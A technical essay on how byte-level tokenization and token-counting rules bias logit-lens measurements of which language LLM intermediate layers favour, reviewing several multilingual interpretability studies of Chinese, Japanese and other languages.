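To keep the starting-token rule for a model with a byte-level tokenizer, a researcher has to build the list of starting tokens differently. For 花, the list may need the two-byte fragment E8 8A as well as E8 and 花 itself, and a text search would miss both fragments. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) describes a method for making a model copy its input exactly that would also work here. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which each token sits at the end of the path formed by its bytes. To find the starting tokens of 花, a program follows E8, then 8A, then B1, and collects every token on that path.

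For 准备, the path continues into the second character, so the program would also find tokens for the whole word or for 准 plus part of 备, if the vocabulary has them.

### Whether one-token words weaken the detour through English

In the repetition task, the Chinese word rose together with the English one, or faster, whereas in German, French and Russian the English word still came first. Wendler and colleagues suggest tokenization may be the reason. All of their Chinese words are single tokens, so the model could go straight to the answer, while most of the Russian words need several.

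If they are right, a Chinese word that Llama 2 has to write in bytes should look more English in the middle layers than 花 does. The 139 words would then understate the detour through English for Chinese as a whole. The counts for the repetition task, together with those from an additional experiment on Estonian, are as follows:

| Language | Words | One-token words | Share | Repetition task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
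| Chinese | 139 | 139 | 100% | Rises with English or faster |
| French | 56 | 31 | 55% | English first |
| German | 104 | 45 | 43% | English first |
| Russian | 115 | 15 | 13% | English first |
| Estonian | 99 | 1 | 1% | Overtakes English in intermediate layers |

The first four rows fit the suggestion but are weak evidence for it. Chinese also differs from the other three languages in its script, and the researchers picked the Chinese words from the vocabulary but got the others by translation. If the share of one-token words were decisive, French should also show a clearly weaker detour than Russian, but the study does not claim this.

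Estonian is evidence against the suggestion. Only one of its 99 words is a single token, so English should have come first by a wide margin. Instead, the Estonian results were closer to the Chinese results than those of any other language. In the translation task, English appeared in the middle layers and Estonian at the end, which is the usual order. The model never succeeded at the cloze task, so that result provides little evidence.

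At least two explanations could reconcile the Estonian result with the suggestion. Llama 2's training data contained little Estonian, so the model may copy the letters of many words without activating a meaning, and so without activating anything close to English. The counting rule could also be partly responsible. Estonian words break into short pieces in the Latin alphabet, and the rule may count probability for those pieces that belongs to words in other languages. This would happen less with Russian, because its pieces are in Cyrillic. The study tests neither explanation, and it ran Estonian only on the smallest model.

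This result, from one language in one model, shows that a word can overtake English early without having its own token, but it doesn't refute the idea that available tokens matter. I would put little weight on the comparison between languages, because a comparison within one language would be more informative. The German list already contains 45 one-token words and 59 that need more than one. For Chinese, a researcher could compare characters that have a token with characters that need bytes. The byte count would have to be accurate, because overestimating the probability of Chinese could hide the detour through English that the test is looking for.

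### What later studies did with the rule

Later studies changed the lists of acceptable words more than the treatment of bytes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, added synonyms from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, so "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" all count as French for "shop". They copied hidden vectors from one translation prompt into another and used the rule to see which word the model then produced.

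The study excluded pairs of concepts whose words share a starting token, so that each concept's count stayed separate. This rule excludes many more pairs once the lists of starting tokens include bytes. Nearly all Han characters in ordinary text begin with one of six lead bytes, so at least about one in six random pairs of Chinese words would share one. The study's definition of starting tokens does not treat bytes separately.

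*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, 2025) compares three models using the same word lists in 13 languages. Aya-23-8B was trained on a balanced mix of languages, while Llama 3.1-8B was trained mostly on English. Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B is Llama 2 with further training on Chinese and about 20,000 tokens added to its vocabulary. The researchers added up the probabilities of all synonyms in each language and applied a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches.

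When Aya-23 translated from English to Chinese, English was the strongest language, but several others appeared in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor target language. In Llama 3.1, English led until the final layers. In Chinese-LLaMA-2, Chinese led in most layers even though the source words were English. Over 54 translation tasks, Aya-23's language probabilities differed significantly from those of each of the other models in 8 of the 13 languages.

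Trinley and colleagues interpret the Japanese tokens as a sign that Aya-23 makes use of related languages. Shared tokens could explain at least some of them, and the researchers acknowledge that some overlap between Japanese and Chinese probably remains. Their sample prompt includes the word "heart", which is 心脏 in Chinese and 心臓 in Japanese, so both can start with the token 心. Japanese also appeared in Chinese-LLaMA-2, which doesn't officially support the language. Shared tokens would explain that better than balanced training would.

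Byte-level tokens would make the overlap worse. "Ant", also in the sample prompt, is 蚂蚁 in Chinese and 蟻 in Japanese. The two words share no character, but both begin with the byte E8. The paper does not discuss bytes, so it is hard to judge whether they contributed.

The threshold could have the opposite effect. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.08 to a whole character and 0.07 to a fragment of it. If the 0.1 threshold applies to each token separately, it removes both, although they add up to 0.15.

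In *Getting More from Less*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) were mainly concerned about overlap with English. They asked models to classify product reviews as positive or negative, and applied the lens to answers in Chinese, Japanese and Russian because these share no prefixes with the English answers. Mistral-7B went through an English stage, but Qwen1.5-1.8B did not. Leaving bytes out of the count can't explain why Qwen1.5 lacked this stage, because that would hide Chinese or Japanese and leave English unchanged.

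Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) note in the limitations of *RomanLens* that tokenizers which split characters into several bytes complicate the use of the lens. They took word data from Wendler and colleagues, added synonyms, and looked for words spelled in Latin letters in the last ten layers. They found such spellings in six of the seven languages they measured, all but Chinese. Byte tokens don't explain this exception, because spelling Chinese in Latin letters doesn't require them.

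Their counting rule includes prefixes and leading spaces but omits the clause about UTF-8. If their program followed the rule exactly, it missed every native-script word that had to start with a byte token. This could affect another of their findings, that translations in Latin spelling emerge one or two layers earlier than translations in the native script, because a word whose byte token wasn't counted would seem to emerge late or never. The risk is greater for Llama 2 than for Gemma 2, whose vocabulary is several times larger. Since they found the same delay in both models, missing byte tokens are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

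Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied the rule to Llama 2, Aya-23 and the more multilingual Apertus, using 16,146 translation prompts in nine languages. English was neither source nor target in the main comparison, but it competed strongly in Llama 2, less in Aya-23 and least in Apertus. Chinese was the only one of the nine languages that uses Han characters, so a lead byte such as 0xE8 could not be confused with Japanese.

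When Bayazit and colleagues needed shares that add up to one, they divided each language's sum by the total for all candidate languages. An error in one language's sum then changes every other language's share. In the invented readout for 花, with only Chinese and English as candidates, the exact calculation gives Chinese a share of 12%. The rule that includes the byte gives 23%, and the rule that leaves it out gives 8%.

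## Multiplying the probabilities of a word's pieces

The starting-token rule checks only how a word begins. Zhong and colleagues instead read a probability for each of the word's tokens and multiply them, so they can study ordinary two-character words even when the model has to write them in bytes.

### One layer, several positions

For a chosen layer i, the method works as follows:

1. The tokenizer splits the expected word into tokens x1, x2, … xn.
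2. The model reads the prompt, and the lens at layer i gives the probability of x1.
3. The researcher adds x1 to the prompt, whatever the model would have written itself, and reads the probability of x2 at the same layer.
4. The researcher repeats this up to xn and multiplies all the probabilities.

As a formula:

P_i(word) = p_i(x1 | prompt) × p_i(x2 | prompt, x1) × … × p_i(xn | prompt, x1, …, xn−1)

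If a vocabulary has a token for 备 but none for 准, the word 准备 takes four tokens (E5, 87, 86 and 备), and the method needs readouts at four positions. A single run on the prompt plus the first three tokens provides all four, because each position depends only on the text up to that point.

A layer's vectors depend only on the layers below it, so cutting the model off after layer i and attaching the output step there gives a shorter but working language model. The product P_i(word) is the probability that this shorter model would generate exactly the word's tokens next. But only the first factor comes from the end of the prompt, where the input does not yet include any of the answer.

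In their 2024 preprint, Zhong and colleagues explain that they chose two-character words because Chinese and Japanese share many characters, and a single character often has no clear meaning on its own. Their word pairs can still overlap. "Principle" is 原则 in Chinese and 原則 in Japanese, so the starting-token rule could count 原 for both languages.

The product can separate the two words, but only after 原. If the vocabulary also lacks 则 (E5 88 99) and 則 (E5 89 87), the next token is E5 for both words, and they differ only from the third token on. By then the prompt already contains 原, which is half the answer, and the first byte of the other half.

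### Results for 166 words

Zhong and colleagues took word pairs with the same meaning but different written forms from a database comparing Japanese and Chinese vocabulary. They had GPT-4 translate the Japanese words into English and French, corrected the mistakes, and ended up with 166 words in each language. One cloze prompt described the art of sound that people can hear, and the model had to answer 音楽 ("music"). The prompts included two solved examples for the cloze task and four for translation.

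The study compares Llama 2 with Swallow and its Chinese counterpart, Chinese-LLaMA-2, and with LLM-jp-3 and Baichuan2, which learned from English and either Japanese or Chinese from the start. The cloze results differed by type of training:

| Training | Models | Intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly English | Llama 2 | English |
| Llama 2 plus further training | Swallow, Chinese-LLaMA-2 | Both languages, usually with English ahead |
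| Two languages from the start | LLM-jp-3, Baichuan2 | Mainly Japanese or Chinese, with little English |

French and Arabic models followed the same general pattern. The main exception was Lucie, a French-English model that sometimes gave English words a higher probability. The researchers attribute this to English words that also exist in French.

In translation, Swallow and LLM-jp-3 gave Japanese words more probability in the later intermediate layers when the target language was closer to Japanese, and in earlier ones when the source language was closer. The Chinese models showed a similar pattern with Chinese. In LLM-jp-3 and Baichuan2, probability often peaked first for a latent language close to the source, then for one close to the target, and finally for the target language itself.

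The 2024 preprint found a similar effect in an older model, LLM-jp v2.0. Japanese had much more probability than English when the answer had to be Chinese, and English had more than Japanese when it had to be French. Swallow's one exception was in translation between French and Chinese, where it gave Japanese more probability when the target was French. The researchers suspected that French-Chinese word pairs in its training data were the cause but could not easily check.

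### Each extra piece can lower the score

Suppose a layer gives the three pieces of a Chinese word probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The word's score is their product, 0.144. An English word made of a single token with probability 0.3 scores about twice as high, even though the first token of each word has the same probability.

In the final layer of a well-trained model, this difference can be correct. The first piece of the Chinese word might also begin other words, and multiplying by the probabilities of the later pieces removes those words' share. Splitting does not in itself lower the probability, since a perfect model with a single token for 准 would give it the same probability as the product of the probabilities of its three bytes.

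Unlike the final layer, intermediate layers are not required by training to predict the next token directly. Suppose every readout at some layer gives the correct token a probability of 0.5. A one-token English word then scores 0.5, while a four-token Chinese word scores 0.0625. The Chinese word reaches 0.5 only when its four token probabilities have a geometric mean of about 0.84, which usually happens in a later layer. The Chinese curve therefore rises later, which can make the model's detour through English look longer than it is.

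The penalty applies to any word with many pieces, so a rare English word that takes four tokens would be at a disadvantage against a Chinese word with its own token. In Llama 2, though, a typical comparison is between a common English word and a Chinese or Japanese word that may contain byte tokens, so the error mostly favours English.

### Later pieces use part of the answer

The later factors can't raise the product above the first token's probability, because none is larger than one, but they do change what the score measures. After 音, a model may predict 楽 because 音楽 is a common Japanese word, even if the layer does not encode that the French source word means "music".

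UTF-8 itself also makes later byte tokens easier to predict. After the byte E5, only 64 bytes can continue a valid character. A layer that had learned this rule but nothing about the word would give the correct byte a probability of about 1/64, or 1.6%. That is 500 times the probability it would get if every token in Llama 2's vocabulary were equally likely.

*Beyond Perplexity* (2026), a study of whether language models write valid UTF-8, reports 51 failures in which a model produced a valid continuation byte, but the wrong one for the character. The model chose 80 in all eight failures after E3 and 97 in all four after EC. These cases don't show how often such errors occur, but they suggest that a model can have a default second byte after a given first byte. If the correct byte happens to be the default, its high probability is weak evidence for the word.

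### Correcting for length

A common correction is to take the nth root of the product for a word with n tokens, which is equivalent to averaging the tokens' log probabilities. For the invented word with pieces at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the cube root of 0.144 is about 0.52. The split word now scores higher than the one-token word at 0.3, which reverses their order.

The problem is worse when the continuation bytes are easy to predict. If a layer gives the first byte a probability of 0.01 and each of the next two 0.9, the product is 0.0081 but the length-corrected score is 0.20. The word is very unlikely at that layer, but the two predictable bytes raise its score. Length correction can therefore overstate the probability of a language that the model writes in bytes.

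In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) used this correction on a 1.7-billion-parameter model they had trained on nine languages, including Chinese and Japanese. They scored the words for each concept in all nine languages at every layer. The languages separated only in the top third of the model. The researchers acknowledge that token count still biases the scores after the correction, and that the output matrix adds a bias that depends on the script. Comparing words with equal numbers of tokens would therefore not remove the script bias.

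Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, scored whole answers to multiple-choice questions. They say they normalise by length, but their printed formula adds the token probabilities, which would favour long answers. It would give the invented three-piece word a score of 1.7, which is too high to be a probability. If their code follows the formula, it overstates the scores for any language that needs more tokens than English.

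Lim and colleagues found that smaller Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models favoured English answers in the middle layers, while larger ones leaned towards the language of the question. In the largest Gemma model, the question's language led from layer 22 onwards. Models in the same family share a tokenizer, so token counts alone can't explain the difference between sizes. But a larger model may predict the later tokens of a long answer more confidently, which would raise the answer's score without any change at the first token.

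A study can also keep the product and account for length separately. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) used lens probabilities to predict how long people take to read a word. It summed the negative log probabilities of the word's tokens, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and included word length and frequency as separate factors in the regression. A study of latent language could include the number of tokens as a factor, or plot one-token, two-token and longer words separately.

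### Vocabulary and training data change together

The length penalty also complicates comparisons between models. In the 2024 preprint, Zhong and colleagues compared three models of the same size, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers:

| Model | Vocabulary | Training tokens | Share of Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | 2,000 billion | 0.1% |
| Swallow | 43,176 | 100 billion more, after Llama 2's | 90% of the further training |
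| LLM-jp v2.0 | 96,867 | 300 billion | 50% |

The measured probability of Japanese in the intermediate layers is negligible in Llama 2, noticeable in Swallow and dominant in LLM-jp when the task is in Japanese. Either more Japanese training or a larger vocabulary could produce this pattern. With a larger vocabulary, a Japanese word tends to need fewer tokens, so fewer probabilities are multiplied to get its score. The comparison can't show how much each contributes.

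The Chinese models have the same problem, because Chinese-LLaMA-2's vocabulary grew along with its Chinese training and Baichuan2 has its own tokenizer.

Some of the results don't depend on this comparison. LLM-jp v2.0 gave more probability to Japanese when the target was Chinese and to English when the target was French. The vocabulary and the Japanese and English words were the same in both cases, so the number of pieces can't account for the change.

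Vocabulary also doesn't easily explain why English almost disappeared in LLM-jp's Japanese cloze task. Splitting a Japanese word into fewer pieces would raise its score but would not directly lower the score of an English word. Vocabulary could still have an indirect effect, since a model without a token for 音楽 might learn to keep its vector close to "music", while a model with that token could move its vector directly towards 音楽.

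Another experiment in the preprint provides better evidence for Swallow. The researchers chose 30 English-Japanese word pairs, with each word a single Swallow token. They averaged the difference between the vectors at layers 26 and 40, then added this average to the vectors at layer 26. This changed the most probable tokens at layer 26 from usually the English words to Japanese ones. Since every Japanese word had its own token, the length penalty can't have put English ahead at that layer.

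Thirty words are enough to show that Swallow's English stage is not just a result of splitting words into pieces, but they don't measure how much splitting exaggerates it. A cleaner test would train two models on the same text with different vocabularies. An easier test would repeat the three-model comparison using only words that are a single token in all three models.

### Counting every valid tokenization

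Even without a length penalty, the product can be too low because it counts only one way to write the word. In *What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked three models in which month the Japanese school year begins. The prompt had a blank before 月 ("month"), so the expected answer was 四 ("four"). Llama 2 and Swallow predicted 四, but LLM-jp predicted 四月 ("April") as one token. Counting only the token 四 would miss the probability of 四月, even though 四月 begins with the right character.

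Phan, Amos and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, show how to include such tokens. A token sequence covers a string if its text begins with that string and only its last token runs past the end. The sequence is valid if the tokenizer would produce the same tokens from that text. Then

P(string) = the sum of P(t) over all valid token sequences t that cover the string

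The sum is exact because it counts each possible text once. Each text has one tokenization, which begins with only one of these covering sequences.

Suppose a vocabulary contains the tokens 准, 准备 and 准确 ("accurate"), with invented probabilities of 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. If no other valid sequence covers 准, the character's probability is the sum of these, 0.40, which is twice the probability of its own token. The two tokens E5 87 and 86 also spell 准, but that sequence isn't valid if the tokenizer always merges those bytes.

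Phan and colleagues find the covering sequences by working backwards. They consider each place in the string where the last token could start, tokenize everything before it and check whether the combination is valid. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* uses a faster method for byte-level tokenizers. With tokenizers that merge frequent pairs, a sequence is valid exactly when every two neighbouring tokens form a valid pair, so the method can discard invalid sequences early. On random 100-character passages, the method needed an average of 0.72 extra tokens of computation.

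The same paper tested the conversion on Chinese text with Qwen3-1.7B. The model predicted the next character after a random cut in each of 100,000 documents, and the researchers measured its error in bits per character, where lower is better:

| Method | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction of whole tokens | 3.50 |
| Next character, with the byte-level conversion | 3.43 |
| Next character, without it | 5.47 |

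The conversion preserved the quality of the model's predictions. Without it, ending the prompt in the middle of a usual token made the predictions much worse. For example, the characters 都是 ("are all") can form one token, so the model has learned to give 是 a low probability as a separate token after a prompt that ends with 都, even when 是 is the obvious next character.

Lens prompts can have this problem too. Some vocabularies have tokens that join an opening quotation mark to the start of a word. A prompt that ends with the mark makes those tokens unavailable, which may affect one language more than another.

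### From the output to an intermediate layer

No published study appears to have applied an exact byte-level conversion to an intermediate layer. Bayazit and colleagues describe three ways earlier work turned intermediate readouts into language scores: adding up the probabilities of starting tokens, multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens, and generating text for a language classifier to label. None of these methods uses bytes. Existing work applies the conversion to a model's final output. For example, *Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) uses an approximate version to train one model on the predictions of another with a different vocabulary.

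Much of the procedure would also work for intermediate layers. A model cut off after layer i still assigns a probability to every token sequence, so a researcher could multiply the layer's readouts along each covering sequence and add up the products. This would take no more runs than for the final layer, because each run produces the vectors of every layer. The extra work would be applying the output step at each layer of interest.

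The main difficulty is how to treat invalid sequences. Phan and colleagues set their probability to zero, which is reasonable for a final layer because these sequences never occur in the training text and the model gives them very little probability. An intermediate layer might give much more to the sequence E5 87, 86 even when 准 has its own token, so setting it to zero could understate the probability of Chinese.

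For a single word, a researcher could also include the invalid sequences, because a two-character word has six bytes and there are only 32 ways to divide six bytes into tokens. The model has hardly ever seen invalid sequences and may predict badly after them, so the researcher would need to interpret the results with caution. Reporting the valid and invalid totals separately would show how much including the invalid sequences changes the result.

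The conversion would count tokenizations that the simple product leaves out, but it wouldn't remove the length penalty. If the only valid way to write a word takes four tokens, an intermediate layer still has to predict four tokens in a row.

Measuring only the first byte avoids this problem. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) explains that one set of token probabilities gives the exact distribution of the next byte, but only approximate distributions for later bytes unless the model runs again. To find the probability of E5 at an intermediate layer, a researcher would add up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with that byte, including 准, 准备, E5 87 and E5 itself. The sum requires no multiplication and can be compared across Llama 2, Swallow and LLM-jp despite their different vocabularies, although it would not separate Chinese from Japanese.

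## Sorting tokens by script or language and leaving out the rest

All of these calculations require a known target word. When a model continues a Wikipedia article or starts to reason about a physics problem, many different words could come next, and there is no list of correct answers. Researchers who study such text instead label each vocabulary entry with a script or language, then check which label receives the most probability at each layer. A token that holds only part of a character usually gets no label, and several studies don't report what happens to these tokens.

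### How a token gets its label

A typical program takes four steps:

1. It decodes each vocabulary entry on its own, turning the stored bytes into text.
2. It tests the text against Unicode ranges (Han characters, kana, Korean syllables, Latin letters), a word list or a language detector, and attaches a label.
3. At each layer, it adds up the probabilities of all tokens with the same label, as *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) does with Unicode ranges, or it takes only the label of the most probable token.
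4. It compares the labels from layer to layer.

Partial-character tokens get lost in the first step. Decoded alone, the token E5 87 becomes a replacement character, which Unicode assigns to no particular script. The second step then has nothing left to test:

| Token | Decoded alone | Label by Unicode range | In an English word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| flower | flower | Latin | Yes |
| 准 | 准 | Han | No |
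| E5 87 | � | None | No |
| 9F + 能 | �能 | Han or none | No |
| サー + E3 83 | サー� | Kana or none | No |

The results in the last two rows depend on the exact test. A program that accepts any token containing a Han character counts 9F 能, while one that requires every character to be Han drops it. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) defines a script's tokens, for one of its measurements, as those that begin with a character from that script. Under that rule, サー plus E3 83 would count as Japanese, and 9F 能 would have no script.

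Another weakness of language detectors is that they need more text than a token provides. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) run the detector fastText on whole lines of a model's written reasoning, and still mark a line as unknown when the detector's confidence is below 0.5. A two-character token contains far less evidence of its language than a whole line, and a replacement character contains none.

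A program that instead tests the strings in the vocabulary file keeps the lead bytes of Han characters, but under the GPT-2 scheme it counts them as Latin.

### Three ways to treat what has no label

Suppose a readout gives probability E to tokens labelled English, N to tokens labelled as some other language, and F to partial-character tokens. Digits and punctuation take the rest. A researcher can treat F in three ways:

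| Treatment | English | Non-English |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the partial-character tokens and rescale | E / (1 − F) | N / (1 − F) |
| Put them in "other" | E | N |
| Put them in "non-English" | E | N + F |

Rescaling divides each language's total by the probability that remains after the unsorted tokens are left out, so that the figures add up to one again. This amounts to assuming that partial-character tokens belong to English as often as readable tokens do. When a model is about to write Chinese, nearly all of them belong to Chinese, so rescaling overstates English and understates Chinese. Readers can't detect the error from the published figures, because they still add up to one.

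With an "other" category, the English total is unchanged and only the non-English total is too low. If a paper reports the "other" total, F, the true non-English probability must lie between the reported non-English total, N, and N + F. In practice, "other" often includes digits and punctuation as well, which makes the upper bound too high to be much use.

Counting the tokens as non-English gives that upper end. It overstates the non-English share because English text also contains multi-byte characters, such as curly quotation marks, long dashes, emoji and the é in "café". For example, a model about to write an emoji in English text would seem to have switched languages.

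A study that looks only at the most probable token must either leave the layer unlabeled when that token is a partial character or use the label of the second most probable token. In the earlier invented readout, with 0.45 for 0xE5 and 0.30 for "prepar", the second option would label the layer English, even though the most probable token was the first byte of a Han character.

Wang and colleagues applied the lens to reasoning models and sorted the results by script. They found that the mix of scripts in the intermediate layers closely matches the mix in the written reasoning but consistently leans towards Latin. They prefer scripts to languages because tokens from different scripts do not overlap. That is true of whole characters, but a continuation byte such as 9F occurs in every non-ASCII script.

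The exception could matter for another of their experiments, in which they made models reason in a chosen script by blocking tokens from all other scripts. On logic puzzles in Hindi, reasoning in Latin script improved accuracy by 44% to 115% over the unrestricted models, and reasoning in the native script gave the lowest accuracy for Hindi, Arabic and Japanese. The models descend from Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5, which both have byte-level tokenizers. If the filter blocked partial-character tokens, the models couldn't write any character that lacks its own token. This would hurt Hindi and Japanese much more than English and would explain part of the poor result for native scripts. If the filter allowed those tokens, the models could switch to another script.

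### Chinese sentences from Wikipedia

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the English stage that Wendler and colleagues had found in short word puzzles also appears in ordinary text. Their two measures treat partial-character tokens very differently.

Their first measurement used 1,000 Chinese and English sentences from Wikipedia. At a given point in a Chinese sentence, they compared the lens probability of the next Chinese token with that of the first token of its English translation. In Llama 3, neither was more probable than chance in the early layers. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the English token was much more probable than the Chinese one.

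Finding matching pairs required heavy filtering. The next token had to be a complete Chinese word according to Jieba, a program that divides Chinese text into words, and it had to have an entry in a Chinese-English dictionary. One example is 今天是开心的一天, "today is a happy day". Llama 3 splits it into 今天, 是, 开, 心, 的一 and 天, while Jieba splits it into 今天, 是, 开心, 的 and 一天. Only 今天 ("today") and 是 ("is") pass the first test, and 是 is then excluded because its translation takes more than one token.

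A partial-character token can never be a complete word, so the filter removes every position where one comes next. The probabilities of the remaining pairs are sound, because the researchers compare two entries of the readout without rescaling them. But the sample contains only words common enough to have their own token, much like the 139 words in the Llama 2 study, so it can't show whether the English stage is longer or shorter for words that the model has to spell out in bytes.

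The second measurement covers the whole vocabulary, and it needs no decoding. Wu and colleagues ran each model's tokenizer on mC4, a collection of web pages sorted by language, and counted how often each token occurs in each language. If f(t, L) is the frequency of token t in language L, then

P(L | t) = f(t, L) / the sum of f(t, M) over all languages M

They multiplied this share by the token's lens probability, summed the results over all tokens and rescaled the totals. A token such as "an" therefore counts partly as English, partly as French and partly as German.

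The paper and its appendix do not mention byte tokens. Going by the formula, these tokens are still counted, and their probability is divided among the languages. For example, if 0xE5 made up 2% of the tokens in Chinese text, 1% in Japanese text and almost none elsewhere (invented figures), Chinese would receive about two thirds of the byte's probability and Japanese about one third. That is a reasonable measure of how strongly the byte indicates each language.

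The results are worse for continuation bytes. If 9F makes up 1% of the tokens in Chinese and in Japanese, and 2% in each of three languages that the tokenizer writes almost entirely in bytes, Chinese receives only an eighth of the byte's probability. This matters in the middle of a character, where the right continuation byte may be nearly certain and yet count mostly towards languages unrelated to the text, but it should seldom matter at the start of one, where continuation bytes have little probability.

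The formula gives all languages equal weight, although the models were trained on far more English than any other language. Wu and colleagues point out that realistic weights would strengthen their result by raising the dominant language's share of every token. For byte tokens, such weights would be a mistake. Llama 2's training text contained about 690 times as much English as Chinese, so with weights in that ratio, a byte that is 690 times as frequent in Chinese text as in English text would count as half English.

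The researchers applied this measurement to 10,000 Wikipedia sentences in English and Chinese. When Llama 2 and Llama 3 read Chinese, English dominated the intermediate layers, and Chinese dominated only the last ones. When Baichuan2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, read English, its intermediate layers were closer to Chinese. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models behaved much like the small ones. Because the method keeps byte tokens, these results are less vulnerable than most to errors from leaving them out, and miscounting bytes alone would be unlikely to produce the opposite pattern in Baichuan2.

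BLOOM, a multilingual model, had no clear intermediate language. Its most probable tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. BLOOM's tokenizer is byte-level, so some of those symbols could have been partial characters, but the paper doesn't identify them. The lens also works poorly on BLOOM in general, which may be enough to explain the result.

### Looking only for English words

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had four models each generate 720 sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. They checked whether each word's English equivalent had appeared in the layers beforehand.

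The researchers took the most probable token at each layer and kept those in a standard American English dictionary. They gave this list to GPT-4o with the word and its context. GPT-4o picked the closest English word and rated it from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (an exact translation). They took a rating of 4 or 5 to mean that the model had gone through English, and checked 100 of the ratings by hand.

For Mandarin, where Jieba again marked the word boundaries, the results were as follows. The last column gives the average number of tokens in the Mandarin words of their test set:

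| Model | Mandarin words with an English match | Tokens per Mandarin word |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 1.41 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69% | 3.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% | 1.80 |
| Aya-23 35B | 41% | 1.47 |

The study does not mention partial-character tokens. The dictionary removes them all, along with every complete Chinese word, because none of these are English words. The percentages are therefore not shares of a total. A figure of 55% doesn't mean the other 45% went through Chinese, because the method doesn't test for Chinese and a word can pass through both languages. Dropping the tokens can't inflate these figures the way rescaling does.

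Partial-character tokens can still affect the result indirectly. When one of them is the most probable token at a layer, it hides any English word in second place, which makes the model look less English. But a word that takes several tokens may offer several positions where an English word could match, and if the researchers pooled the lists from all those positions, words split into more tokens would match more often. This second effect can't explain the ranking of the models, because Gemma has the highest match rate and the fewest tokens per word, but it could have raised Mixtral's figure.

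Mixtral's average of 3.52 is probably too high, though. According to the study, none of the Mandarin words is a single token in Mixtral, even though the list includes 水 ("water") and 大 ("big"). Tokenizers of this type often put a separate space marker before a standalone Chinese word, and the count seems to include it. Without the marker, the average would be closer to 2.5.

The ratings are also fairly generous. In one of the worked examples given to GPT-4o, "how" counts as a close synonym of the Dutch "waarop", meaning "on which". With a list of ten or more English words to choose from, some matches will be accidental. A useful baseline would be the match rate when GPT-4o is given another word's list. Schut and colleagues separate out one source of false matches, words spelled the same in both languages, such as "water" in Dutch. Mandarin has no such words, so this problem doesn't affect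 its figures.

### English against everything else in a Japanese reasoning model

In *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, Yuu Jinnai trained a model called CAT-Thinking to write its reasoning in Japanese, then used the lens to check whether the intermediate layers had changed as well as the output. CAT-Thinking builds on the Swallow project's Japanese version of Qwen3-8B, and Jinnai compared it with both that version and the original Qwen3-8B.

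Jinnai recorded the five most probable tokens at each layer, at the position where the model writes the first token of its reasoning. The prompts were science questions from GPQA in English and Japanese, competition mathematics from AIME 2026 and programming tasks from HumanEval. Each set had 50 prompts, except AIME, which had 30. Because Chinese and Japanese share many characters, Jinnai reports only a preference for non-English over English tokens, although the plot captions label it a preference for Japanese.

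The original Qwen3-8B turned to English earlier than the other two models. The next table shows CAT-Thinking's average preference for non-English tokens minus Swallow's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | Middle layers | Last six layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, English | −0.098 | +0.435 |
| GPQA, Japanese | −0.053 | +0.569 |
| AIME 2026 | +0.021 | +0.341 |
| HumanEval | +0.033 | +0.553 |

At the very last layer, CAT-Thinking's preference was close to 1 on every task, and Swallow's was between 0 and 0.16.

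The study doesn't include a rule for classifying tokens as English or for handling partial-character tokens. If every token not classified as English counts as non-English, that group includes partial characters and perhaps digits and symbols. This would mainly affect the early layers, where the most probable tokens are close to arbitrary. The large differences in the last six layers are unlikely to depend on it, because the two models share most of their vocabulary and are both close to a definite output by then.

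Those late differences are also weaker evidence than they seem. CAT-Thinking begins its reasoning 84.8% of the time with some version of one stock question, asking whether it may solve this kind of problem. On the GPQA and AIME problems, the rate is almost 100%. So at the position where Jinnai applied the lens, the model is usually about to start a memorised phrase. A strong preference for Japanese there is little evidence of which language the layers favour in the middle of an argument. Readouts from later in the reasoning would be more informative.

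Sorting tokens only into English and non-English also hides a difference that Jinnai could see by eye. CAT-Thinking's tokens looked mostly Japanese from the early layers on, while Qwen3-8B and Swallow showed many Chinese ones. The paper recommends that studies of these languages report either this coarse split or upper and lower bounds. It does not calculate bounds, but they would be easy to add. Kana tokens are certainly Japanese, so their total is a lower bound on the number of Japanese tokens. Adding the Han tokens and the partial-character tokens that could begin kana or Han characters gives an upper bound.

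For finished text, the study uses a simpler test and counts any reasoning with at least one hiragana character as Japanese. This works because Japanese passages almost always contain hiragana, although a single token often doesn't.

### Latin letters that do not spell English

Sorting by script or language can mislabel tokens that decode correctly. Before a model writes a word in a non-Latin script, its late layers sometimes decode to pieces of the same word in Latin letters. Gurgurov and colleagues show this for Llama 2 13B as it converts the Malayalam word for "tiger", *kaduva*, into the Devanagari script. The pieces "ka", "adu" and "va" appear in the middle and upper layers, and the Devanagari characters replace them only near the final layer.

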